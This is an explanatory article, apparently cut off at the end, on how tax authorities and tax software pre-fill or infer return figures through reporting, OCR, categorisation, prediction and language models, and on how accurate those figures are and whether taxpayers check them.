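# Machine-learning suggested values in electronic tax filing and whether users check them

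## What pre-filled and suggested tax figures are

A pre-filled tax return is a return in which some fields already contain figures when the taxpayer first opens it. The tax authority usually fills in these fields, taking most of the figures from reports sent by employers, banks and pension funds. The taxpayer reviews the return, makes any necessary changes or additions, and files it. Commercial tax software similarly fills in fields from documents its users upload. Tax authorities and software companies also use machine learning, which relies on statistical models fitted to past data instead of rules written by a programmer. Some of these models produce figures, such as a total read from a photographed receipt or an estimate of what a similar taxpayer would deduct. Whether the return is correct then depends partly on whether the person who receives such a figure checks it or accepts it unchecked.

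### One return, several origins

Suppose Karin works at a dental practice and tunes pianos at weekends. When she opens her tax return online in spring, the wage field already holds €38,000, which the practice reported to the tax authority after the end of the year. The field for bank interest holds €210, which her bank reported. Both are reported values, which means the tax authority copied them from information supplied by an employer, bank or other third party.

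Further down, the field for her commute holds 14 kilometres, which Karin entered herself a year ago and the system carried forward. Carried-forward figures are correct only as long as the facts behind them stay the same. Karin has since moved closer to work and the true distance is now 6 kilometres, but no employer or bank sends the authority anything that would reveal the change.

Suggested values are figures that software has inferred (read, categorised, predicted or generated) and offers or enters for the taxpayer's approval. For example, Karin starts with empty fields for her piano business. She photographs a receipt for tuning tools, and the software reads the total, €84, and files it under equipment. Because she has entered no car costs, it also offers her €600, a typical amount for people with businesses like hers. These values can be wrong in different ways. The software may miss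 the decimal point in €84.00 or put the tools under the wrong heading. The €600 may be an accurate average for similar businesses but wrong for Karin, who cycles to her customers.

A "pre-filled value" is any figure already in a field when the taxpayer opens the return, whatever its origin. Karin's wages and her commuting distance are both pre-filled, but the €84 is not, since it appeared only after she uploaded the receipt. If the software had worked out the €600 overnight and entered it before she logged in, that figure would be both suggested and pre-filled. Studies of pre-filled returns are usually studies of reported values. Their findings may not apply to suggested values, because people may well treat a figure from their employer differently from a model's estimate.

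A single figure can also have a mixed origin. If an online marketplace reports that it paid Karin €1,900, and the software classes the money as business income when she had actually sold her old furniture, the amount is reported and the category is inferred. If she accepts the €600 this year and the system carries it forward, next spring it will look like a figure she entered herself.

Where a figure comes from also determines what she can check it against. She can check the wages against her payslips, the commute against a map, and the tools against the paper receipt. She can check the €600 only against her own records of what she spent, and she would have had little need for the estimate if those records were in order.

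### Third-party reporting and its gaps

Third-party reporting is the duty of someone other than the taxpayer to tell the tax authority what the taxpayer earned or paid. It covers wages well, as Karin's job at the dental practice shows. The practice already runs a payroll and withholds tax from her pay. It has little to gain by not reporting her salary, because it wants to deduct that salary from its own profit. The figure it holds is also very nearly the one her return needs.

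None of this applies to the family that pays Karin €90 in cash for a Saturday morning's work. The family keeps no books, cannot deduct the payment and usually has no duty to report it. Even if every customer did report, the tax authority would know her revenue but not her profit, because customers don't know what she spends on tools and travel.

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from Denmark. For *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues (2010) drew a representative sample of over 40,000 individual filers, and the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income reported by third parties and 37% for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of all income. According to the NBER's summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the economists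 attributed this more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. The experiment, run in 2007 and 2008, studied concealment and did not test the accuracy of pre-filled figures or involve figures inferred by software. But it found that evasion was concentrated in income that third parties do not report, which is also where an inferred figure would be most useful and hardest to verify.

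Governments have been narrowing the gap by extending the reports. Among tax administrations surveyed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, 46.6% required at least some taxpayers to use electronic invoices that pass data to the authority in 2023, and 53.4% received data from cash registers or other devices that record sales (*Tax Administration 2025*, 2025). The OECD gives the example of Brazil, which has introduced electronic receipts for health services. The system loads each receipt into the patient's return as a deductible expense and into the practitioner's return as income.

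The Tax Policy Center, an American research group, lists capital gains, most business income, employees' business expenses and some deductions as hard to pre-fill. More reporting would supply some of the missing amounts, but it would not always determine the tax owed. For example, a local government can report that a homeowner paid property tax without knowing how much of the payment qualifies for relief.

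### From Denmark to most tax administrations

Denmark became the first country to pre-fill returns in the late 1980s. According to the Tax Policy Center, the tax authority filled in what employers and other independent parties had reported and sent the return to the taxpayer. The taxpayer then accepted it or added what was missing, such as self-employment income. Before pre-filling returns, both Denmark and Norway simplified their rules for computing income, and Norway also cut the number of deductions and allowances. The early spread of pre-filling thus depended partly on tax law, since a simple tax leaves fewer fields that only the taxpayer can fill.

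Pre-filling remained largely a Nordic practice for some time. In January 2008 the OECD still described it as a concept that had become prominent in the previous five to ten years. *When Government Pre-Fills Income Tax Returns* (2014), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes the OECD's 2013 survey, which named seven countries whose tax authorities could generate a full return: Chile, Denmark, Finland, Malta, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden. By the Tax Policy Center's count, 28 OECD countries pre-filled at least some kinds of income by 2020. As of January 2024 the United States did not do so at the federal level, and California and Colorado had both tried it briefly and stopped.

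The latest OECD figures cover 58 advanced and emerging economies and describe 2023. In that year 87.7% of administrations pre-filled personal income tax returns, up from 78.9% in 2018 and unchanged since 2021. The headline is a little generous. Among the administrations that pre-fill, 98% enter personal information but only 88% enter wages, so the share of all administrations that pre-fill wages works out at about 77%. Coverage falls away further down the return, as the OECD data show:

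| Kind of figure | Share of pre-filling administrations that enter it, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Wages and salary | 88% |
| Pensions | 82% |
| Interest received | 58% |
| Dividends | 56% |
| Capital gains and losses | 40% |
| Pension contributions and savings (deduction) | 52% |
| Certain insurance premiums (deduction) | 50% |
| Donations (deduction) | 42% |
| Interest on loans and mortgages (deduction) | 40% |
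| Health expenses other than premiums (deduction) | 28% |
| Childcare (deduction) | 26% |

In the OECD's *Welcome to the tech-enabled tax administration of the future* (2025), around 60% of 54 administrations reported that they could completely pre-fill the returns of many personal taxpayers, though the OECD did not check this. The taxpayer then has to agree to the return or supply further information, and in some systems the authority treats no response within a set period as agreement. If Karin lived under such a system and did nothing, the authority could treat her as having agreed to a return that left out her piano income.

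### How much of this is artificial intelligence

The share of tax administrations using artificial intelligence (AI), which the OECD takes to include machine learning, rose from 8.6% in 2016 to 29.8% in 2018 and 69.0% in 2023, according to the OECD's 2025 report. Another 24.1% were implementing it in 2023. The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) gives a figure of over 90%, but this also uses 2023 data and includes administrations still implementing AI. The OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* (2025), based on a separate 2024 survey, reports that more than 70% of 54 administrations use AI. *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), from the International Growth Centre, a development research body, cites the OECD's inventory for a much lower figure, 48.5%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the inventory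 covers over a hundred administrations, many of them outside the 54.

These percentages do not measure how many taxpayers find an inferred figure in their return, and administrations use most of this AI for other purposes. In 2024 the most common use was detecting evasion and fraud (74.4%), followed by risk assessment (64.1%). The OECD appears to have calculated both shares only among administrations that use AI, since they fit a base of 39, or 72% of the 54 administrations. If so, 29 administrations used AI to detect evasion and fraud.

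AI help with the return itself is much rarer. The OECD reports that 22.2% of administrations used AI other than chatbots in their dealings with taxpayers in 2024, and a third of those used it to assist with filing. That comes to four administrations out of 54. Even in these four, "assist" may mean explaining a field rather than filling it in. In January, the OECD adviser Stenbøg (2026) presented slides titled *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, which chart five uses of AI, none of them filing, and list "Assisting Tax Filing" under emerging directions.

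*Tax administration*, an undated OECD web page, claims that tax administrations increasingly use AI to pre-fill returns and to catch errors at submission. It gives no figures, and an increase from a very low base would be consistent with the survey. The surveys also leave out commercial tax software. A taxpayer whose program reads her receipts may well be approving suggested values every year even if her country's tax authority uses no AI.

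### Leaving a wrong figure, changing a right one

Suppose Karin earned €38,000, but her wage field holds €39,000 because the dental practice counted a €1,000 bonus twice. If she leaves it, she makes an undercorrection, which means leaving a wrong suggested or pre-filled value unchanged. Suppose instead that the field correctly holds €38,000, but Karin multiplies her monthly pay by twelve, forgets her holiday allowance and types in €36,500. This is an overcorrection, which means changing a suggested or pre-filled value that was right. Any measure meant to make people check more carefully has to be judged on both, since a taxpayer who distrusts every figure will catch some errors and introduce others.

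Psychologists have named several tendencies that could lead to undercorrection. The default effect is the tendency to keep an option that is already set. Karin leaves the 14 kilometres in place because they are already there, whereas an empty field would have made her work out the distance from her new flat. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output while discounting or not seeking contrary information. The term would naturally describe a case where the software reads her €84 receipt as €840 and she approves it, with the receipt beside her keyboard, because she thinks the program is better with numbers than she is.

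Omission bias is the tendency to judge leaving a wrong uncorrected less harshly than actively committing the same wrong. Suppose a music school paid Karin €1,500 but reported only €1,200. She would never type in a figure that was €300 too low, yet she may feel much easier about leaving someone else's incorrect figure in place, even though the tax lost is the same.

All three tendencies lead taxpayers to leave the field unchanged. Taxpayers also leave it unchanged when they have checked the figure and found it correct, or when they have noticed a mistake in their favour and want the money. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a count of returns filed without changes how many people failed to check, or why. To find out, they need to know which figures were wrong and in which direction, and preferably to have varied whether a figure appeared or where people believed it came from.

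Overstating income or leaving out a deduction makes the taxpayer overpay, and the opposite errors cost the treasury money. An inflated health receipt in the Brazilian system could do both if it raised the patient's deduction and the practitioner's taxable income.

Losses to taxpayers are easy to overlook because nobody audits a person for claiming too little. In *Evidence on unclaimed charitable contributions from the Introduction of third-part information reporting*, Gillitzer and Skov found evidence of such losses after Denmark began to pre-fill charitable deductions in 2008. The number of deductions claimed doubled and their total value rose by 15%. They saw no sign that people had changed how they gave, and there were almost no exaggerated claims in a randomised audit from before the reform. They concluded that many eligible donors had not been claiming what they were owed. The sums were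 small. If existing claims stayed the same, each new one was worth on average about 15% of an old one. The pre-filled figures were reported values, and they helped taxpayers because they were complete. A taxpayer who relies on the authority to list her donations may lose the relief on any gift that a charity forgets to report.

The taxpayer normally remains responsible for the return, no matter who entered the figures. For example, Georgia's tax authority offers small businesses an "Auto-Fill" button, which it introduced with the returns for December 2024 and which about 20,000 taxpayers have used. According to the OECD, taxpayers who use the button must then review the figures and verify that they are accurate.

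## How software produces a suggested figure

Taxpayers can check a suggested value more easily if they know how the software produced it. The software may have read the figure from a document, assigned an expense to a category, predicted an amount from data on other taxpayers or earlier years, or used a language model to write the entry. It often uses more than one of these methods for a single entry. For example, the program had to read Karin's €84 receipt before it could categorise the expense.

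### Reading a document

Older document readers work in three stages, according to *HYCEDIS* (2022). The software first finds the text in the image, which on Karin's receipt means drawing boxes around the patches of print. Optical character recognition (OCR) then converts the shapes in each box into characters, such as "TOTAL" and "84.00". Finally, the software matches each value to a field, so that it records the total as €84.00 and not as the €100.00 she handed over in cash, which is printed one line below.

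Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can do all this at once. The software sends the model a picture of the page and a list of the fields to read, and the model returns a value for each. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, regard this step as largely solved, but they think the models lack a reliable signal of when they have misread something.

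The software must then put the value on the right line of the return. On a standard form, the wage figure is always in the same box and always belongs on the same line, so the software only has to recognise the form and look up the line. TaxAct (2026), an American tax software company, says its upload feature recognises the type of form, extracts the key information and fills in the matching fields. A shop receipt has no numbered boxes, so the software also has to infer which heading the expense belongs under.

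The typical error is a misread character. Jin and colleagues list pairs that look alike, such as 0 and O, 1 and l, or 5 and S. A faded decimal point can turn 84.00 into 8400. A misread figure looks as clear on screen as a correct one because the program displays typed text instead of the smudged original. Karin would probably notice €8,400 for tuning tools but might well miss an incorrect €34.

### Confidence scores

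A confidence score is a model's estimate of the probability that its output is right. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that nine in ten of the fields scored 0.9 are correct. A company can then set a threshold, accept the fields that score above it and send the rest to a person to check, who in consumer tax software is usually the taxpayer.

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model to rate its confidence. Jin and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tried this with two vision-language models on invoices and advertising order forms. They measured the chance that a correct reading would get a higher score than a wrong one, which is 0.5 if the scores are worthless and 1 if they separate the two perfectly. The models' stated confidence reached only 0.55 to 0.74. Asking a model five times and counting how often its answers agreed did no better,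 because many errors were systematic. For example, if a crease makes an 8 look like a 3, the model may read a 3 every time.

The bank's researchers therefore built a score from evidence outside the model. They checked whether the print was legible and whether OCR gave the same characters, and compared the value's position on the page with its position in earlier documents of similar layout. They also checked whether the content was consistent, for example whether net amount plus tax equalled the gross amount, and whether a second model returned the same value. Another statistical model combined these checks into one probability, and the measure rose to between 0.90 and 0.99. The most influential signal was the number of similar layouts the system had on file, which suggests that a standard wage form would score better than a receipt from a small shop.

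They then chose the threshold on a separate set of documents to keep the error rate among approved fields below a given limit. At a limit of 10%, the system could approve 49–72% of fields without human review, compared with 0.1–7.0% using the models' own signals. But a 10% limit allows 60 wrong values among 600 approved ones, which would be loose for a tax return. The documents were also not tax forms. Real returns are confidential, and the American individual returns in *ExtractBench* (2026), a test set, are ones that public officials had released.

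A small worked example in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) makes the arithmetic visible. The score is the sum of four parts:

- 0.30 if the exact figure appears in the document's text
- 0.40 if it stands directly after a label such as "Total Due"
- 0.15 if it is a well-formed amount of money
- 0.15 if it lies in a plausible range

Suppose the software mistakes Karin's €100.00 in cash for the total. The figure is in the text, well formed and plausible, but it has the wrong label, so it scores 0.60 and a sensible threshold would stop it. If the OCR instead misreads 84.00 as 34.00, the text contains "34.00" right after "TOTAL", and the wrong figure scores a perfect 1.00 because the software checks it against the misread text.

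Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, found that a language model asked to fill a particular field tends to produce a value even when the document contains none. He therefore had the model read each invoice twice, first asking for each field by name and then for whatever relevant values it could find. He treated a value as suspect if only the first reading produced it. Combined with evidence about legibility and position, this comparison separated right from wrong readings much better than the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. His main test covered only 267 fields and used GPT-4o, now an old model.

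Scores can also be too low. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), the average score was 0.781, which would mean about one error in five if it were an accuracy rate, but the auditors who reviewed the extracted values found them all correct.

### Categorising an expense

Once the software has read an amount and the few words describing it, it uses them to choose a category. Bank transactions have especially short descriptions. Visa limits merchant names to 25 characters, so many descriptions consist of abbreviations.

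*Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks* (Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that categorizes transactions in Intuit's bookkeeping program, which receives about 6.2 billion of them a year. The system first writes each transaction as a short sentence containing the amount, the description, any memo and whether the business paid or received the money. A neural network turns this sentence into a list of numbers, and does the same for the name of each category. During training, the researchers adjusted the network until the numbers for a transaction were close to those for the category its user had chosen and far from those for the other categories.

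The system then searches the same company's past transactions for similar ones. It scores each for similarity, with 1 as a perfect match, and copies the categories of the closest transactions that score above 0.8. If this yields fewer than five categories, a second network, which also draws on other businesses' records, supplies the rest. The user gets a ranked list of five. In tests on past transactions, the right category came first about 69% of the time and was in the list 88% of the time. Intuit was still preparing the system for use when the paper appeared.

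Each category also belongs to a broader account type that corresponds to the tax code. "Airfare", for instance, falls under "Business Expenses". Choosing a bookkeeping category therefore also determines where the amount is counted for tax.

In these tests, a suggestion counts as right if it matches the category the business itself had used, which may differ from what tax law requires. If Karin has booked her private phone bill as a business cost every month for a year, the system will find twelve nearly identical payments and suggest the same wrong category for the thirteenth.

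Some developers start from rules of thumb instead of users' choices. *Scalable and Weakly Supervised Bank Transaction Classification* (2023) describes software that cleans and groups transactions and uses such rules to give them their first labels. A neural network then learns from those labels. The network could learn the same mistake from a careless rule, such as one that counts every petrol station purchase as business travel.

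The typical error is a private expense categorized as a business one. Suppose Karin, a piano tuner, pays €140 at a music shop for her niece's birthday ukulele. The program shows the shop's name, the date, the amount and the category "Equipment". The first three are correct, and the category is plausible because piano tuners do buy things in music shops. It is wrong because the ukulele was for her niece, but the transaction data doesn't include that fact, so even a better classifier could not recover it.

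### Predicting an amount from similar taxpayers

When there is no document to read, the software predicts the figure. The nearest-neighbour method predicts a taxpayer's figure from the figures of the most similar taxpayers. It requires a measure of similarity, a choice of how many neighbours to use (usually written k) and a way to combine their figures.

Suppose the software wants to estimate Karin's car costs and knows two things about each piano tuner, yearly revenue and number of customer visits. With r for revenue in thousands of euros and v for visits in tens, the distance between Karin and taxpayer i is

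distance = √[(r − rᵢ)² + (v − vᵢ)²]

The software picks the k taxpayers with the smallest distances and averages their car costs, y:

estimate = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

Karin has a revenue of €8,000 and makes 90 visits, so r = 8 and v = 9. The software compares her with five invented colleagues:

| Taxpayer | Revenue (€1,000s) | Visits (tens) | Distance from Karin | Car costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
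| Anna | 8 | 10 | 1.0 | €550 |
| Bruno | 10 | 9 | 2.0 | €600 |
| Carla | 9 | 11 | 2.2 | €650 |
| Elif | 4 | 6 | 5.0 | €250 |
| David | 14 | 17 | 10.0 | €1,400 |

With k = 3, the neighbours are Anna, Bruno and Carla. Karin sees the mean of their figures, (550 + 600 + 650) / 3 = €600.

Suppose Carla typed an extra zero and claimed €6,500. The mean jumps to (550 + 600 + 6,500) / 3 = €2,550, although nothing about Karin has changed. The median, the middle figure when they are sorted by size, is still €600. A developer worried about odd returns in the data would prefer the median.

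Neither helps Karin, who cycles to her customers and has no car costs. The median limits the effect of one unusual neighbour, but it doesn't correct for Karin being different from her neighbours. A confidence score might not reveal the problem either. Her three neighbours originally claimed between €550 and €650, so a score based on how closely their claims agree would be high.

The developer's choices also affect who counts as similar. If the formula used revenue in single euros, a difference of €1,000 would outweigh any realistic difference in visits. Adding "owns a car" to the data would put Karin among other cyclists, but someone would have to think of asking about it.

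The neighbours' returns are also an imperfect guide because they record what people claimed, not what they were entitled to claim. Many of the Danish donors Gillitzer and Skov studied had never claimed tax relief on their donations, so a model trained on their old returns would have suggested too little.

The same method can use the taxpayer's own past returns. If last year's return is the only neighbour, the prediction is last year's figure. Averaging several years reduces the effect of an unusual year, but the estimate then follows a real change more slowly. After Karin's move, an average of her earlier commutes would still be 14 kilometres.

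The typical error is a normal amount that is wrong for the person filing. For example, the form might show "Car costs: €600", perhaps with an accurate note that this amount is typical for similar businesses. A test for implausible amounts would miss the error because the method is designed to produce plausible ones.

There is little evidence that tax products fill in amounts this way. Intuit's undated post *Yes, Machine Learning Can Help Make Tax Preparation Less Painful* describes comparing a florist with every other florist who has filed through TurboTax, the company's tax program, and recommending deductions on that basis, but it calls this a vision. At the time, TurboTax used machine learning for narrower advice, such as whether to list deductions individually and which ones to consider. Such advice might suggest that Karin look into car costs, which is a much weaker intervention than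 entering €600 for her.

### Generating entries with a language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Given a taxpayer's documents, a description of the form and instructions, it can write a list of entries, which the software places in the return. It can also work out which entries the return needs and how a rule applies to them, which a plain document reader cannot do.

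Some companies now let the model operate the software as well. TaxGPT (2026) announced an "agent" for professional tax preparers. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of actions. According to the company, this one reads wage statements and other documents, opens the tax software in a browser, enters the data, runs the software's checks and flags whatever needs human judgment. A second agent compares the return with the documents before an accountant signs off. The company claims a 90% cut in the time needed for a first draft.

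Intuit describes a similar division of labour for ordinary taxpayers. Mark Notarainni, who runs its consumer business, said in Accounting Today's *Intuit infuses Credit Karma, TurboTax with AI agents* that the agents read and interpret the data and enter it in the form, "and then you validate." He also stressed that the AI does not file the return by itself.

A language model can misread a digit, but its more characteristic error is applying a rule from last year. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, the tax professor Caroline Bruckner points out that government websites carry old rules alongside new ones, so a chatbot may list deductions that no longer apply. A model can also misinterpret a current source. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, gives the example of an official form headed "No tax on overtime", which could lead a model to wrongly conclude that all overtime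 pay is tax-free.

Suppose the flat-rate allowance for working at home was €1,000 last year and is €800 this year. The model enters €1,000 in the right field and adds a fluent sentence about who qualifies. If Karin checks the figure, she will most likely look at last year's return, which also shows €1,000, so the wrong figure will seem correct.

Both experts were talking about general chatbots. A company can reduce the risk by supplying the model with this year's rules, and a tax expert at Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told CBS News that the product's own models are up to date and validated by professionals. Another remedy is to have conventional software do the calculation instead of the language model. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed for simple American returns, and they still used the wrong tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility. The models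 dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better, but ordinary software has calculated tax returns without such mistakes for decades. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), the language model only translates the law and the taxpayer's situation into formal logic, and a conventional program works out the tax.

### From inferred inputs to exact arithmetic

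The best-documented calculation system in a consumer product is Intuit's tax knowledge graph. *Tax Knowledge Graph for a Smarter and More Personalized TurboTax* (Yu, McCluskey and Mukherjee, 2020) describes it as a network of tens of thousands of small calculations, in which the result of one is an input to the next. Most follow a few patterns, such as "add" and "subtract". In the paper's example from the American return, one calculation adds the tax already withheld to other payments, and the next subtracts the total tax from that sum to get the overpayment. When a user changes an entry, the engine recalculates only the parts that depend on it.

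The software can also follow the links backwards. If a user asks why her refund is so small, it finds the calculation that produced the refund, then the calculations that produced its inputs, and so on. Intuit calls this feature "Explain Why".

A second kind of graph determines eligibility. Yu and colleagues give the example of a benefit for people who live in California and are over 18. If someone's recorded age is 17, the engine rules her out and skips the question about where she lives, which keeps the interview short.

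Developers also use machine learning to produce the software's calculations before any taxpayer uses it. Tax forms change every year, and sometimes several times within a year, according to *Method and System for Automatically Extracting Relevant Tax Terms* (Mukherjee and Yaghoobzadeh, 2018), a patent application for software that derives calculations from the wording of forms and instructions. Yu and colleagues report that such methods produced the calculations for 5,496 of 7,590 Canadian form fields, or 72%. A mistake at this stage would affect every user who needs that line, so it would do more damage than a misread receipt, but testing is also more likely to catch it.

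Intuit says that in TurboTax the knowledge engine still calculates the tax, and a language model, Anthropic's Claude, explains the result. It describes its new AI agents for tax year 2026 as built on a "deterministic" calculation engine, one that always gives the same result for the same inputs.

That property doesn't help when an input is wrong. Suppose the software reads Karin's €84 receipt as €840. The engine subtracts €840 from her revenue, so her profit is €756 too low. If she pays 30% tax on each additional euro, her tax is €226.80 too low, even though the engine's arithmetic is correct. "Explain Why" would trace the tax back to her profit, and her profit back to €840 of equipment, but no further, because the graph doesn't include the receipt that could show the figure is wrong.

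A wrong input can remove the question that might have exposed it. If the software misreads a date of birth and records a 21-year-old Californian as 17, the engine rules out the benefit in Yu and colleagues' example and skips the question about residence, so she gets a shorter interview and sees no sign of the mistake.

The companies' guarantees tend to follow the same boundary. Intuit advertises a "100% accuracy guarantee" for Credit Karma Tax, a filing service it launched in 2026, and promises to cover the penalty and interest if a calculation error leads to a penalty. It is unclear whether that promise covers a mistake caused by a misread receipt, since the calculation itself would be correct.

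### What current products fill in

The companies' documents from 2025 and 2026 show that reading is the established method and that categorising and generating are starting to appear. They show little sign of software predicting amounts from other taxpayers' data. The middle column gives each company's own description, and the third column classifies it by the methods above.

| Product | What the company says it does | Method |
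|---|---|---|
| TurboTax, 2025 filing season (Intuit) | Extracts data from ten common forms with Google's Document AI and Gemini models and fills in the return | Reading, partly with a language model |
| TurboTax, November 2025 (Intuit) | Automates data entry for 90% of the most commonly used forms | Reading and direct import |
| Business Expense Maximization Assistant, "coming soon" in November 2025 (Intuit) | Sorts expenses from spreadsheets according to tax authority guidelines | Categorising |
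| Outcome Maximization Assistant, November 2025 (Intuit) | Predicts which deductions and credits may apply | Prediction, with no mention of filling in amounts |
| TurboTax Intelligence, tax year 2026 (Intuit) | Moves data from documents into the return, looks for deductions and resolves potential errors | Reading, probably with generated entries |
| Credit Karma Tax, 2026 (Intuit) | Pre-fills the return from photos and imported forms | Reading and direct import |
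| Document upload, January 2026 (TaxAct) | Recognises the form, extracts the data and fills in the matching fields | Reading |
| Tax Prep Agent, March 2026 (TaxGPT) | Enters data in professional tax software | Generating |

The 90% in Intuit's November 2025 announcement is the share of common forms that the software can handle, not the share of entries it gets right. It includes forms that reach the software in two ways. Some come straight from banks and brokers, and if they arrive as data, the software only has to copy them. Others come as files that the software must interpret. Fortune (2025) reports an example from Intuit's finance chief in which the agent prompts the user to download her broker's record of securities sales and share it, then works through the document. A copied figure and an inferred one may look the same in the finished return.

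Intuit also says that people who used its deduction-finding AI claimed $173 more in the credits and deductions it covers. An assistant that adjusts the purchase cost of investments lowered users' taxable income by a median of $12,000 in a pilot. Both figures measure how much less income or tax people reported, so a wrong deduction would raise them just as a correct one would.

Software labelled "AI" does not always fill anything in. H&R Block (2026), another large American tax preparation company, describes its AI Tax Assist as giving instant answers to users' questions, though it says other parts of its software analyse each return for credits and deductions. Tax authorities have published less detail than the companies, and the OECD's survey does not show whether any authority fills in inferred figures.

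## Testing whether the figures are right

To test whether a tax product's figures are correct, a tester has to know the right figures and decide what to measure. The tester can count the correct fields, or the returns in which every field is correct, and can also work out how much the errors would cost the taxpayer or the treasury. Advertised savings cannot show whether the figures are correct.

### Fields, returns and money

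Suppose software fills in 20 fields of Karin's return and gets each field right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So almost one return in five contains an error. At 95% accuracy per field, the chance that all 20 fields are right falls to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, and about two returns in three contain an error. To get 95% of returns entirely right, the software would need an accuracy of 99.74% per field, or about one error in 390 fields.

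Errors are often not independent. For example, a blurred photograph of a wage statement can make every figure taken from it wrong. If 1,000 returns have 20 fields each and 1% of the fields are wrong, there are 200 errors. If each error is in a different return, 80% of returns are free of error. If the errors fill every field of ten returns, 99% are. With n fields and an accuracy of p per field, the share of error-free returns can lie anywhere between 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p. For 20 fields at 95% accuracy, that range is 0 to 95%, so a company that publishes only its field accuracy tells customers almost nothing about their chance of a correct return.

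The share of fields that are wrong and the share of forms with at least one wrong field can move in opposite directions. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a system that fills in forms from healthcare phone calls. For two periods in late 2025, the developer had people recheck every field in a random 2.5% of calls. From the first period to the second, the share of wrong fields rose from 0.117% to 0.17%, but the share of calls with at least one wrong field fell from 0.58% to 0.44%. Either the errors were concentrated in fewer calls or the forms had become shorter.

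A misread receipt causes an error in every line of the tax return that depends on it. If the receipt is for Karin's equipment, a tester who counts wrong lines will record four errors, in equipment costs, profit, taxable income and tax, although Karin has to correct only the equipment costs.

Counting wrong fields also ignores the amounts. Reading €84 as €34 and reading €38,000 as €33,000 each count as one wrong field, but the second error is a hundred times larger. Averaging the errors in euros can mislead too. If the software overstates one person's tax by €500 and understates another's by €500, the average error is zero, though both returns are wrong. Overstatements and understatements therefore need separate figures.

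### How much official data could fill in

The most thorough accuracy test of a pre-filled return did not involve machine learning. Goodman, Lim and colleagues (*Automatic Tax Filing*, 2022) simulated what would have happened if the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had pre-filled everyone's return for 2019. They used 344,400 actual returns, weighted to represent all 152 million. They took each filer's income from reports by employers, banks and other third parties, and the family situation from the previous year's return.

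The economists defined success in two ways. First, they listed 22 situations that would almost certainly make the pre-filled return wrong, such as a new baby, a deduction that no third party reports, or wages that differ from the employer's report by more than $500. The 48% of returns with none of these counted as successes. Second, they ran the simulated return through a tax calculator and compared the result with the tax the person had declared. The two amounts were within $100 of each other for 41% of returns. The economists call the two results an upper and a lower bound, though only loosely, since the list leaves out some situations and the calculator leaves out some rules. The second figure drops to 33% if the tax has to match within $10 and rises to 55% if $500 is close enough.

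Self-employed people were the largest group whose returns could not be pre-filled correctly. For 16% of taxpayers, business income did not match what third parties had reported. Karin's piano business would put her in this group. Another 11% itemized deductions, which nearly always included property tax, other state and local taxes or donations that the IRS could not see. Family changes made other returns wrong, and asking taxpayers about their current household first would have raised the success rate by about five percentage points. The success rate fell as income rose, from 60–80% in the bottom tenth of incomes to 10–30% in the top tenth.

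More surprisingly, the method also failed for many people with very simple taxes. It succeeded for only 78–82% of single people who had no dependents, no income other than wages below $100,000, and no deductions unknown to the IRS. In 70% of this group's failures, as judged by the list of situations, the wages on the return differed from those the employer had reported. Tips, a faulty employer report or a taxpayer's mistake could explain some of these cases.

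That last possibility weakens the method because the economists assumed the filed return was correct. If someone had understated her wages, a correct pre-filled figure counted as wrong. When Goodman and colleagues ignored all mismatches in wages, interest, dividends and pensions, the upper figure rose from 48% to 56%. Some of those mismatches were not the taxpayer's fault, so the real correction is smaller than eight percentage points.

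The results for single lines show how empty fields can flatter a test. Most people have no capital gains, and a pre-filled zero is right for them. Among those who do have gains, the simulation was wrong more often than right:

| Line of the return | Right, all taxpayers | Right, taxpayers with an amount on that line |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 92% | 90% |
| Taxable interest | 97% | 92% |
| Qualified dividends | 98% | 91% |
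| Pensions and retirement accounts | 93% | 81% |
| Capital gains | 89% | 44% |
| Business, rental and other additional income | 70% | 24% |
| Earned income tax credit (for low earners) | 89% | 46% |

These shares cover only households whose composition had not changed. For the same households, adjusted gross income, the total on which much of the later calculation depends, was right in only 50.7% of cases. If errors on the table's six income lines were independent, all six would be right in 50.5% of cases. The two numbers are close partly by luck, since the total also includes other items, but a total can be wrong half the time even when each of the six lines is usually right.

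Most of the faulty returns would have been easy to fix for someone who knew what was missing. About 52% of all returns had at least one of the 22 failure situations, and 29% had exactly one. Fixing a single failure usually meant editing one line or completing one extra form.

By the second test, the simulated tax was too high on 62 million returns, by $4,200 on average, and too low on 28 million, by $8,800 on average. (The $4,200 appears as a median in the paper's introduction but as the mean in its table.) The medians are much closer together, at $1,400 and $1,300, because a minority of very large errors pulls up both averages. Multiplying the average errors by the number of returns gives about $260 billion in overstatements and nearly $250 billion in understatements. Because these almost cancel, the net overstatement averages only roughly $150 per faulty return, although the typical error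 is about nine times as large.

If taxpayers corrected only the errors that cost them money, the overstatements and understatements would not cancel out, and Goodman and colleagues estimate that income tax revenue would fall by 18%. They offer this as an extreme case, which leaves open how close real taxpayers would come to it.

The simulation measures how much of a return the available data could fill in. Better software for reading documents would not help with a donation that no one reports to the IRS. In the 52–59% of returns that failed, a taxpayer or a program that infers figures would have to supply the rest.

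### Missing and duplicate slips in Canada

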